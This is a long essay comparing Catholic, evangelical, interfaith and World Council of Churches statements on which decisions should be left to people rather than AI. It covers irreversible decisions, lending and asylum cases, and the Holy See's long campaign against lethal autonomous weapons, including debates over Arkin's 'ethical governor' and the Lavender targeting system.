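Golway writes as a systems theorist, and his objection, which is fair, is about engineering more than theology. Reserving the last step for a person does little good if the earlier steps have left her nothing to weigh. Leo's remark about neutrality provides part of an answer, and he proposes remedies in later paragraphs. But Golway's criticism still counts against anyone who applies the Catholic texts by asking only who took the last step.

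### Testing the rule on irreversible decisions

The encyclical's firmest sentence is in paragraph 198, where Leo rules out leaving lethal or "otherwise irreversible" decisions to machines. Killing in war is the obvious case, but "otherwise irreversible" sounds broader. Even if Leo was thinking mainly of weapons, it is worth asking whether the idea works in civilian life.

Irreversibility is an appealing reason to reserve a decision for people, but it isn't sufficient by itself. Accountability after the event does some good when a mistake can be appealed and corrected, whereas an irreversible decision has to be right the first time. That requirement alone favours whoever makes the fewest mistakes, which in some fields may be software. To conclude that a person should decide, Leo also needs the claim that a being without conscience should not settle such matters, however accurate it is.

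Whether the rule would let software refuse Marta's loan depends on what makes a decision irreversible. The bank can reverse its refusal tomorrow, and she can try another lender today, but she could permanently lose the delivery contract to a competitor while she looks for the money. If lasting effects make a decision irreversible, almost every decision qualifies, since nobody can return lost time. If a decision is irreversible only when an official can't formally cancel it, very little qualifies apart from killing, surgery and the destruction of irreplaceable things. The rule needs a standard between these two, such as grave and lasting harm to a person. Most loan refusals would then fall outside the rule, and Marta would have to rely on the advice to be cautious and the warning about full delegation.

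Deportation is a harder case because the decision can go from reversible to irreversible within a day. If an immigration office refuses a man's asylum claim, officials can withdraw the order for his removal while he is still in the country. Once he has landed, a court may rule that he should never have been sent, but the ruling is of little use to him if the police he fled from were waiting at the airport.

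A government could exploit this by letting software refuse the claim and issue the order, then stationing an officer at the departure gate to confirm the removal. The government could say that it had complied because a human took the irreversible step. But the officer would have only a passenger list and a few minutes, and the software would have processed the evidence for and against the man's claim weeks earlier.

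It would be more faithful to apply the rule at the point where people stop seriously reconsidering the case. If the man has time, a lawyer and a judge who reads his file afresh, an automated refusal can still be corrected, though he has reason to dislike it. If he has none of these, the refusal is practically final when the software issues it, and the rule should apply then. Whether a decision is reversible therefore depends partly on the courts and legal aid.

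When pressure in a chemical reactor climbs past a limit, an automatic emergency shutdown closes the valves within about a second. An operator who had to approve this might be too late to prevent an explosion. The shutdown is normally reversible, and the company loses a batch and some production, whereas an explosion would kill people. So the rule permits the automatic system, and the purpose of the rule even favours it.

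Some ships and factories put out fires by flooding a closed room with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside. Designers can add an alarm and a delay so people can get out, but some risk remains. Taken literally, a ban on lethal decisions by machines might forbid such a system from starting automatically, even where waiting for a person to activate it would kill more people than it saved. I doubt any reader of the encyclical would accept this result.

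The engineers made the fire system's decision when they set its trigger, but the bank manager who set Marta's cut-off could say the same about her credit decision. The systems differ in what they assess. The fire system responds to heat and smoke, while credit and asylum software estimates what a particular person will do, or whether his story is believable. This suggests that irreversibility, which affects how bad an error would be, is only part of what makes a decision unfit for a machine. It also matters whether the decision involves judging someone.

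### Where bishops' conferences put the line

Bishops have mostly used more general language. ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence* summarises a statement that the bishops of the European Union adopted in Brussels in October 2026. The statement's eight principles include that human dignity and agency "must remain paramount" and that responsibility, transparency and accountability must accompany AI. As ICN lists them, none of the eight specifies a decision that software may not make. The bishops ask a good deal of European governments, but an official deciding whether to automate asylum refusals would need to consult the papal texts.

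*Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop* (Christian, 2026) reports that Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose told his fellow U.S. bishops in November that people must stay in control of AI and that time is short. Cantú, whose diocese includes Silicon Valley, leads a task force that the bishops set up after the encyclical to put Leo's vision into practice. Requiring people to control AI is less strict than requiring them to make each decision. A bank controls its loan software if it can change the cut-off or switch the system off, even when nobody reviews the individual refusals.

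The chairmen of six committees of the US bishops' conference set a different limit in an earlier letter, sent to the leaders of Congress in June 2025. They wrote that AI should supplement what human beings do, "not replace them or their moral judgments". They were more definite about weapons, calling human control over any system essential. The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026) still treated the letter as the best guide to the bishops' position a year later.

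The phrase "moral judgments" classifies decisions by the kind of thinking they need, whereas *Antiqua et Nova* classifies them largely by field and Leo's paragraph 198 by consequence. The American wording is easy to apply to the chemical reactor, since closing a valve at a set pressure takes no moral judgment at the time. It is harder to apply to Marta's case. Estimating that she has a 71% chance of repaying on time is a calculation, but deciding that 71% is too low means weighing the bank's losses against her livelihood, which is a moral judgment. The bank's manager made that judgment once, for everybody, when he set the cut-off. The bishops' letter leaves open whether that was enough or whether someone has to make it again for her.

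## Where do evangelical and interfaith statements draw the line?

In Washington on 11 April 2019, nearly six years before the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, the Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released twelve articles on AI. The ERLC's *Nine months later* describes them as the first such principles from a Protestant group. Christianity Today (2019) counted about 65 initial endorsers, including the Southern Baptist president J. D. Greear and the professors Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches, reprints the full text.

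Each article opens with an affirmation and closes with a denial. In Article 3, the signatories affirm the use of AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making". They deny that people "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI, now or in the future.

The affirmation allows decision support even on moral questions. Jonas, the loan officer, could ask a program whether it is fair to hold a missed payment from two years ago against Marta, as long as he treats the reply as advice.

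The denial is harder to interpret because "can or should" joins two different claims. If people *cannot* cede accountability, a bank that automates every refusal remains accountable and breaks no rule by automating. If they *should not*, the article still lets the bank automate but forbids it from evading accountability.

A stricter reading depends on the word "responsibilities", which can mean blame for a result or duties that come with a job. In the second sense, if judging applications is one of Jonas's responsibilities, he cedes it by handing the work to software, which the article forbids. But the surrounding sentences favour the first meaning. The signatories explain that God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they create, which assumes that the tools will act. On balance, Article 3 requires accountability but leaves open who or what decides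 a case.

The article on medicine has no rule like the Vatican's, which says that doctors must never delegate treatment decisions to AI. The signatories welcome better diagnosis and treatment as "common grace", meaning God's kindness to believers and unbelievers alike, and they want the usual principles of medical ethics to guide both. One of those principles is autonomy, so a patient could presumably still refuse a treatment, but a hospital could let software choose which treatment to offer her.

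The signatories accept AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance, provided that nobody uses it to "dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm" people. The word "depersonalize" could support an argument against arresting people based on risk scores, but the signatories don't make that argument or give a rule about who should decide on an arrest.

They come closer to one in the article on bias, which calls for "continual human oversight and discretion". The same article recommends AI as a tool for finding and removing bias in human decisions. So Jonas would check the software for unfairness to couriers and also use it to check his own decisions for unfairness to people with foreign surnames. The article gives no rule for what to do when his judgment and the software's output conflict.

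### War and government

Article 10 requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled by AI", but it does not require a human decision. "Conducted" suggests that AI may carry out the attack itself, and a review can come afterwards. Suppose a navy sets a ship's gun to fire at any fast boat that comes within a kilometre at night, and an officer reviews the recordings the next morning. The navy could argue that this satisfies the requirement, although nobody decided to fire on any particular boat.

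The denial in the same article sounds stricter. The signatories deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI", and "agency" seems to mean more than blame. The word "can" again makes this a statement about what is possible, though someone could still argue from "agency" that no gun should ever fire by itself. The signatories expected the system to take actions, since they also hold human agents fully responsible for "any actions taken by the system". They hoped, too, that AI might save lives and protect non-combatants, a reason that would favour whichever arrangement killed the fewest civilians.

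Their phrase "substantially enabled" also covers software that only picks out targets for a pilot, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. But the pilot's own approval might count as the required oversight, even if she gave it in seconds.

The firmest sentence, in Article 11 on public policy, states that AI, however advanced, should never be "delegated the governing authority" that God has granted to human beings alone. This bans the delegation itself, so a government couldn't comply by accepting the blame for the AI's decisions.

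How much the article forbids depends on what counts as governing. The article cites Romans 13, in which Paul describes rulers as God's servants who punish wrongdoers, and it lists punishing "those who do evil" among the purposes of government. Sentencing would then count as governing, and a ruling on whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home probably would too. If so, the article protects the prisoner in Pope Francis's example better than *Antiqua et Nova* does, but protects a hospital patient less well. A very broad reading would forbid even automatic parking fines. The article doesn't protect Marta on any reading, because her bank doesn't govern anyone.

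Article 11 is also hard to reconcile with Article 10, because a state's power to kill in war looks like a clear case of governing authority. The ship's gun would pass Article 10 but fail Article 11. Perhaps the signatories were imagining an AI that ruled a country and did not think of firing a gun as governing.

### Responsibility in the 2023 resolution

Four years later, the Southern Baptist Convention's messengers declared that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God, bear the moral responsibility" for developing and using AI. "We" here means humankind, so a bank couldn't use the sentence to determine which of its employees must answer to Marta. The sentence also appears in the preamble, among the "whereas" clauses. In the clauses that follow, the messengers ask leaders to use AI with "the utmost care and discernment" and ask users not to deceive or exploit people, but they set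 no rule on who should make a decision.

The messengers expected AI to "surpass human ability in particular ways", and they based human worth on a status that God grants, not on anything people can do. Advances in AI therefore can't refute their position, but it also supports fewer conclusions. It explains why Marta's worth doesn't depend on her credit score, but it doesn't explain why Jonas, rather than the software, should read her file.

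### The Rome Call and the religions that signed it

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has signatories from more religions than the evangelical texts have, but its demands on this point are weaker. The Academy signed it on 28 February that year with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories promote them under the name "algor-ethics", the idea that developers should build ethics into a system from the start.

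None of the six reserves a decision for a person. The text calls for a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn "the logic behind the algorithms used to make decisions". An explanation would have helped OQ, a woman from whom the German credit agency SCHUFA withheld the factors behind her score, but it would not have given her a person to reconsider her loan. The drafters also assumed that algorithms make decisions, yet a few lines later they wrote of "computer-aided" decision-making as if it were the same thing. They came closest to distinguishing the two in the introduction, where they hoped that technology would leave human beings "supported rather than gradually replaced". That hope is for society as a whole, and it is unclear whether an automated loan desk would be consistent with it.

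The responsibility principle has two versions. In the 2020 text, people who design and deploy AI must "proceed with responsibility and transparency". Rome Call's *The call*, on the initiative's website, now states the principle as "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". The second wording is stronger because under the first, a careful designer might leave the company before anything goes wrong, and nobody would be left to answer for it. But both versions ask only for accountability, and the second does not object to the machine acting.

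Representatives of the Abrahamic religions signed the Rome Call at the Vatican in 2023, according to IBM. On 10 July 2024, leaders from several Asian traditions, including Buddhism, Shinto, Hinduism and Sikhism, signed it in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reported eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. The organisers were the Pontifical Academy, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. They noted that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition and called the Rome Call platform "representative of most people on the planet". The signatures don't support that claim, because a leader can sign for an institution without its members knowing about the document or agreeing with it.

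The new signatories joined the existing Call, and the meeting added a supplement on generative AI, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*. Under the heading of accountability, the Addendum calls for reliable ways to trace where images, video and audio came from. Such tracing could help against fake news, but it would not affect a prisoner waiting for a ruling. The Addendum contains nothing on final decisions.

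The organisers also presented a separate document, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, which warns of weapons that attack "without the intervention of human judgment" and warns that governments may leave the use of nuclear weapons "up to the judgment of AI". It calls for an end to all armed conflicts, the abolition of nuclear weapons, and a commitment to avoid using AI "to harm or destroy life". A general who personally approved every AI-assisted strike would still break that commitment. The Appeal therefore condemns delegating killing to AI but does not require a human to decide instead, because it opposes the killing whoever makes the decision.

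### A tool under human control

In September 2025, a working group met at the Vatican to write an appeal to Pope Leo XIV. Paolo Benanti, Pope Francis's former adviser on AI, took part, according to a participant's account, *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025). The appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, represents the views of experts and scholars of many faiths and backgrounds, not those of their religious institutions.

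They want AI to be "a tool, not an authority", and write that "over-delegating decisions is morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". "Over-" implies that some delegation is acceptable, but they do not say how much. A legislator would have to set that limit before a court could enforce the ban.

The multi-faith group's appeal is clearer about killing, where it does require a human decision. AI must "never be allowed to make life or death decisions", especially in military applications, law enforcement, border control, healthcare or judicial decisions. Read naturally, the rule covers only life-or-death matters within those fields, which would leave out most criminal sentences and most medical treatments. Asylum refusals are again a difficult case, because the official who signs one may regard it as paperwork even when a person's life depends on it.

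The authors hold developers, vendors, companies, deployers, users, institutes and governments accountable. If a lender rejects an applicant because of a faulty score, each of them can blame another.

A month later, Jewish and Christian leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rome. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin among the signatories. The signatories ask that AI be "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". They also complain that "Authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment and agency", which describes well what goes wrong when Jonas simply defers to his screen.

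The signatories of the Joint Statement do not turn this complaint into a requirement that humans make the final decision. They do require human control, most clearly over superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They oppose developing it until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the public wants it. This is control over the technology as a whole, like the control that Bishop Cantú asked for. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers range from the Congress of Christian Leaders to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, similarly describes itself as a declaration "for keeping humans in charge".

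Kristine Torjesen, a signatory and president of the faith and science organisation BioLogos, was more definite in an article of her own, where she called for an international ban on using AI "to autonomously wage war".

The coalition met again in Athens in 2026 and reaffirmed the statement. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, the coalition also launched Moral Compass, an initiative whose work will include developing tools to assess how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. A useful tool would have to define what "under human control" means for a particular system.

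### The World Council of Churches on targeting

The World Council of Churches (WCC) brings together 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches. The WCC's *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023) reports that in June 2023 its central committee invited members to press governments for "appropriate regulatory regimes and accountability frameworks". The request includes no rule about final decisions. In the WCC's *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee's moderator, Bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, calls responsibility "the central characteristic of human handling of AI" and an indispensable part of people's relationship to God.

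Eight days after that address, the Council announced that it had signed a far stricter statement. The statement, published by Amnesty International as *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), calls on states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting, including software that only supports a human decision. Palombaro (2026), in *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare*, reported 226 signatories.

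The signatories say militaries must never reduce a decision to kill to "purely accepting or rejecting the recommendations of AI systems". This rules out, for killing, the arrangement in which Jonas sees "refuse" on his screen and clicks to approve it. The signatories argue that software can make human review a formality even when it doesn't make the final decision. As evidence, they cite reports that Israel and the United States struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can work at once and may have prepared some strikes beforehand. The signatories acknowledge that much is still unclear about AI's role.

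They also limit their objection to existing technology, arguing that meaningful human control is impossible "at present". They want states to stop selling or exporting AI support for non-lethal military purposes until genuine accountability and control become possible. Better systems or procedures could therefore change their verdict, at least on those uses.

It is uncertain how far the Council's member churches share this position. In the World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026), Peter Prove, who directs its international affairs commission, explained the signature by referring to autonomous weapons that can operate "without meaningful human control" and linked it to the Council's existing campaign for a pre-emptive ban on "killer robots". But the joint statement would rule out targeting software even when a person makes the decision to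 strike, which such a ban would allow. The Council's executive committee had finished a meeting days earlier, and the five statements and one minute listed in the World Council of Churches' *WCC executive committee closes after time of drawing together in hope* (2026) concern other subjects. A signature on a text with 225 other signatories is weaker evidence of what the churches believe than a statement from their own governing body would be.

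### Do different beliefs produce different lines?

People who share the belief that God made humans in his image draw the line in different places. The evangelicals of 2019 called for "oversight or review" of lethal action, and the Jewish and Christian leaders of 2025 called for human control of AI in general. Torjesen wants a ban on autonomous war. The strictest text on military advice, the joint statement on warfare, contains no theology. It is based on international humanitarian law, which obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions.

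This isn't surprising, because the belief mainly establishes that people matter and that machines can't answer to God. A rule about decisions requires a further premise, such as that a person is wronged when nobody considers her case. Many Christians would accept that premise, but so would many atheists, who could then reach the same rule.

Stewardship, the belief that God has put people in charge of creation on his behalf, can support delegating work to AI, but it can also limit what people may delegate. A steward may hire people and use machines, and he answers to the owner for the results. The evangelicals reason this way when they describe the proper use of AI as obedience to God's command to steward creation, and this reasoning supports a rule of accountability. But a steward can't pass his office to anyone he likes. That seems to be the thought behind Article 11, the clearest case in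 these texts of a religious ground changing where the line falls. If God gave governing authority to human beings alone, they can't transfer it, even to software that would govern well.

The Rome Call does not mention God. It takes its account of dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which a Buddhist or a software company can accept as easily as a bishop. This kind of dignity mainly protects the person affected by a decision. Its first practical application in the text is a ban on discrimination, which a bank could satisfy with well-tested software and no loan officer.

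The religious leaders at Hiroshima appealed to the Golden Rule, which they worded as "what you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others". The rule gives no fixed answer when applied to lending. Jonas might hate a machine refusing him without a hearing. Another man might prefer the machine because he has watched loan officers stiffen at his accent.

### What broad agreement costs

Suppose Marta's bank signs the Rome Call. It publishes how its scoring works, tests the scoring for bias and names a director who answers for every refusal, but it lets the software decide every case. Another signatory is a rabbi who believes that no one should lose a livelihood without a hearing before a person. Both can sign sincerely, so Marta can't tell from the bank's signature whether anyone will read her file.

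The Rome Call needed the companies that build and sell AI as well as the religions, and a ban on automated decisions would presumably have kept some of those companies away. Large groups can agree on something more specific, as 226 signatories did on halting the use of AI in targeting, but most of them were organisations and experts who already opposed it. The Rome Call's vagueness gained it the attention of firms that no church can command. Later groups could also build on it, as the Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome did when they quoted it in their own statement.

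Statements agreed across traditions can still be precise when the signatories are regulating themselves. Christian Daily International's *Swiss churches across five traditions issue joint ethical guidelines on artificial intelligence* describes ten guidelines that five Swiss church bodies, including the Catholic bishops' conference and the Swiss Evangelical Alliance, issued in October 2026. The guidelines are mainly for leaders of churches and church organisations, and one prohibits entering anything covered by pastoral confidentiality into any AI system. A pastor who types a parishioner's confession of adultery into a chatbot knows that he has broken this rule, whereas a bank that had promised to keep its AI under human control would find it much harder to tell whether it had kept its promise.

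## Why does the Holy See oppose machines deciding to take human life?

The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Holy See is a party to the treaty, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

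### Thirteen years of requests

The Holy See addressed drones before it took up autonomous weapons. The US bishops' website lists a speech by the Holy See's representative in Geneva, Tomasi (2013), under the title *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, but the speech dealt only with drones. The Holy See explained to Just Security, a law and policy site, that autonomous weapons would have their own working group in 2014. In 2013, governments had agreed only to discuss these weapons.

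At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi asked states to recognise that "meaningful human involvement" is essential in decisions about life and death. He wanted governments to act before the weapons spread, as they had done with blinding lasers. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the full text of his statement.

A year later he was more specific. According to the text published by Vatican Radio (2015), he called it wise to prohibit weapons that can both kill and escape effective human control, and added that he objected less to autonomy than to that combination. In April 2016, the Holy See's mission asked for a ban on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. That December, governments replaced the informal meetings with a formal expert group. But as the legal scholar Diego Mauri recounts in *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons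 Systems*, they told the group only to explore possible recommendations. By October 2019, 30 states, including the Holy See, wanted a prohibition.

The next review conference, in December 2021, brought no progress towards a treaty. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, blamed the slow pace on resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. Monsignor John Putzer, speaking for the Holy See, expressed disappointment and asked for treaty negotiations, a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime, and a new international organisation through which all states could share AI for peaceful purposes.

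By 2024, the expert group had a draft to work on. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, Balestrero (2024) welcomed the draft's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" but wanted states to agree on what the terms meant. He also raised the distinction Pope Francis had drawn at the G7 between choosing and deciding. In New York the following May, the Holy See (2025) supported a binding ban by 2026. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Holy See repeated its request for a moratorium in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN body in Geneva.

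In November of the deadline year, halfway through the CCW's review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November the members compromised, agreeing to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

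The Holy See got the process for writing rules that it had been requesting for years, but no ban and no promise that the rules will be binding. It also got no moratorium, so armies may go on building the weapons while the experts draft the rules. The process is still a step forward from 2013, when governments were only willing to talk.

### What would count as control?

Diplomats often use "meaningful human control" to mean control with enough knowledge, time and authority to count as a decision to use force, but they have never agreed on a definition. The Holy See's most exact test is in its 2016 working paper, reprinted in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2021). Under this test, human control of a partly autonomous robot can be significant if a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, people know everything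 the robot might do, and they know the place where it operates, including who is there and what could happen.

The ship's gun that fires at any fast boat coming close at night fails this test. An officer on the bridge can switch it off, and everyone knows how it behaves, but nobody knows who will be in the boats, which might carry smugglers or a family fleeing a war. The gun would pass in the middle of an empty test range.

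This test is demanding because an army rarely knows everything about a battlefield. Mauri reads it as also covering supervised weapons that act too fast for any human reaction to matter. An officer who has half a second to press a stop button doesn't meaningfully control the gun. He writes that the Holy See is concerned with whether humans have control in each particular attack.

In 2021, Putzer asked for supervision that is "adequate, meaningful, and consistent". By "consistent" he meant that a weapon must never be able to contradict the purpose that human authority has given it. This requirement rules out a weapon that sets its own goals, but a perfectly obedient weapon would meet it even if ordered to massacre a village. The Holy See must therefore want more than consistency.

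In its 2015 paper, the mission faulted machines for being unable to break the letter of a rule to save its spirit, and it also wanted to prohibit any weapon that might depart from its instructions. These objections conflict, because making a weapon more flexible would also make it less predictable. The position is coherent if we let soldiers depart from the rules because they can answer for it afterwards, but then the objection is about responsibility and has little to do with flexibility.

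### Moral judgment and calculation

The Holy See has given at least four reasons for its position, often in the same speech, and they don't all support the same rule.

One reason is that moral judgment is not calculation. The mission's 2015 paper relies on prudence, the virtue that Francis later invoked at the G7. To apply a law of war, a soldier must interpret both the law and the scene in front of him. A year later, the mission allowed for the sake of argument that a machine might tell combatants from civilians, but denied that it could apply proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. To apply that rule, somebody has to weigh, for example, the destruction of a bridge against the deaths of a family, and the two have no common unit.

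Human commanders have no common unit either. They make rough comparisons, and others later argue about whether these were reasonable. The mission also asked, "how could we programme systems that should transgress their own rules?" That was a fair question about software whose programmers wrote out every rule, but it is a weaker objection to systems that learn from examples, because their programmers never write down most of the rules.

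Tomasi's 2014 argument is stronger because he conceded much more. He said that programming a weapon to comply with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because decisions about life and death call for compassion and insight. George Orwell described such a decision from the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to shoot at Fascist soldiers, but he didn't fire when one ran half-dressed along the top of a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

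The man was a lawful target. As Mauri points out, no law obliges even a human soldier to spare such a person, so the argument from compassion has moral force but no obvious legal force. The man presumably went on fighting and may have killed somebody. A defender of the Holy See has to think that such acts of mercy make war better, even though sparing an enemy can lead to a comrade's death. Many soldiers would agree, though no one could prove it from casualty figures.

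In 2018 the Holy See connected the moral point to law by citing the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where treaties have no specific rule, the clause protects civilians and combatants under the principles of humanity and the public conscience. McIntyre, of Catholic News Service, reported that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, asked a meeting in March 2019 how autonomous weapons could respond to either. Balestrero later cited conferences on the subject as signs of a growing public conscience. Those conferences are weak evidence, since people who attend them tend to be worried already. The 98 states are better evidence, although governments and the public can disagree.

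The Church has previously banned weapons that offend the conscience. In 1139, the Second Lateran Council prohibited crossbows for a time. Mauri explains that a peasant with little training could shoot down a knight with a crossbow, which chivalric society found intolerable. If that was the motive, the moral objection was partly a defense of social rank. Strong feeling against a weapon can justify examining it closely, but we still need to ask what the feeling is about.

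### Who answers for the killing?

The Holy See's argument about responsibility changed within a year. In 2014, Tomasi warned of an "accountability vacuum" in which no one could be held sufficiently accountable. In 2015, he said that the authority that put the weapon into action would clearly be responsible overall, but could always excuse itself by blaming bugs, technical failures or scrambled communications.

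The later claim is more plausible and also easier to answer. A state could make commanders liable for whatever their autonomous weapons do, with no excuse for malfunctions. The mission's paper quotes a legal maxim that supports this, that whoever acts through another acts himself. But under strict liability, a commander might go to prison for a death she neither intended nor could have foreseen, and much of Catholic moral reasoning about killing depends on intention. The principle of double effect, which Tomasi cited, can permit an act with a bad side effect only if the person intends the good result and not the bad one, but when the gun selects the boat, nobody has any intention about the people in it.

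Mauri thinks that the Holy See would object even if lawyers solved the problem of liability. In his example, an autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant without breaking any rule, and every responsible official is identified, but the Holy See would still hold that something had gone wrong.

### Being killed by something that can't recognise you

On this view, the fault would be that the weapon never recognised its target as a person. Jurkovič told the expert group in 2017 that a machine registers a human being as "only a datum", one more group of figures to process. The 2015 paper draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that meeting another person's face awakens our sense of responsibility. The mission also compared armed machines to psychopaths, because both are insensitive to signs of suffering.

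This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the weapon is, so better engineering can't refute it. It may, however, also rule out ordinary artillery, since a crew firing at a grid reference 20 kilometres away sees no faces. The natural reply is that an officer has considered the people there, if only as enemy soldiers, and judged that they may be killed. But then the argument requires human deliberation about the target, and seeing a face is only one thing that helps people deliberate well.

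The Holy See seems willing to accept part of the wider conclusion. Its concern about drones, which have human pilots, came before its concern about autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* repeats Francis's observation that remote control has lessened people's perception of the devastation that weapons cause and of their responsibility for using them. It treats people's distance from the use of weapons as a matter of degree, greatest with autonomous weapons. It quotes his demand that these be prohibited, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", and asks for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for all AI in armaments.

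### Easier wars

The remaining argument is that such machines could make war more common. A government that sends robots loses no soldiers, so attacking does it less political harm. Tomasi said that the technology "makes war too easy". He also expected it to spread, since smaller states and armed groups could copy what larger states had developed. The two dicasteries add that easier war conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. Pope Leo XIV takes up the point in *Magnifica Humanitas*. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes the encyclical as saying that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible".

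This prediction is reasonable, though none of these texts offers evidence that safer weapons have caused more wars. It is also a poor reason to treat machine decisions differently from human ones. Cruise missiles and piloted drones keep an attacker's soldiers safe too, and requiring an officer to approve every robot's shot would restore very little of the political deterrent to war. Mauri similarly objects that arguments about starting wars ignore the question of using force against a particular target. The prediction supports limits on a whole class of weapons, and perhaps several, whether a human or a machine decides to fire.

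### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has been the strongest opponent of these arguments. He thinks robots could eventually behave better in battle than people. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, even at the risk of being destroyed. It doesn't panic or seek revenge. It could also report crimes by the humans around it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones.

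He claimed only that soldiers set a low standard, not that such a machine would be perfect. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He has also supported a moratorium until robots can meet the human standard. The Holy See also wants a moratorium, but as a step towards a permanent ban.

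Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill eight civilians in every 100 attacks and Arkin's robots would kill three. A ban on the robots would then lead to five more civilian deaths per 100 attacks, and anyone who defends it has to explain what justifies those deaths.

In his 2014 speech, Tomasi addressed the "ethical governor" by name and said that it would leave out human involvement, which he considered the fundamental problem. A year later, the mission replied to the point about revenge. It argued that an officer or soldier who is seriously trained in the law and sensitive to human values can reduce the barbarity of war. That is surely true of some soldiers, but the mission was comparing the machine with a well-trained soldier, whereas Arkin was comparing it with the soldiers armies actually have. The mission also complained that designers of "moral machines" often assume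 a utilitarian morality, which needs numbers for the value of each person. This objection largely doesn't apply to Arkin's governor, which works mainly by prohibition.

In his reply, Leo rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that would supposedly make ethical judgments of their own, because moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation". Arkin could accept all of this. A governor could stop a robot from shooting a child without being a moral agent, just as a smoke alarm can save a family without understanding fire. If the aim is to reduce civilian deaths, it matters only whether the governor works.

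The encyclical's answer is therefore incomplete without the other arguments. The argument that robots make war easier answers Arkin by counting civilian deaths, as he does. If robots made attacks three times as common, 300 attacks at his lower rate would wrongly kill nine civilians, one more than soldiers would kill in 100 attacks. The argument about recognition doesn't depend on the number of deaths. It implies that a person has a claim not to be killed unless someone has judged that he in particular may be, even when a machine would have judged correctly. I think this is what the Holy See most deeply believes. It is a serious moral view, but if Arkin is right about the robots, following it could mean that more civilians are wrongly killed, and its defenders should admit this.

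### Twenty seconds to approve a target

So far, the dispute has been about weapons that fire by themselves. Armies also use software that only proposes targets, leaving a person to approve each one.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its partner site Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which estimated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, and described himself as a stamp of approval. A sample check had reportedly found the system wrong in about one case in ten.

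Such a procedure needs little human time. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight-hour days could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

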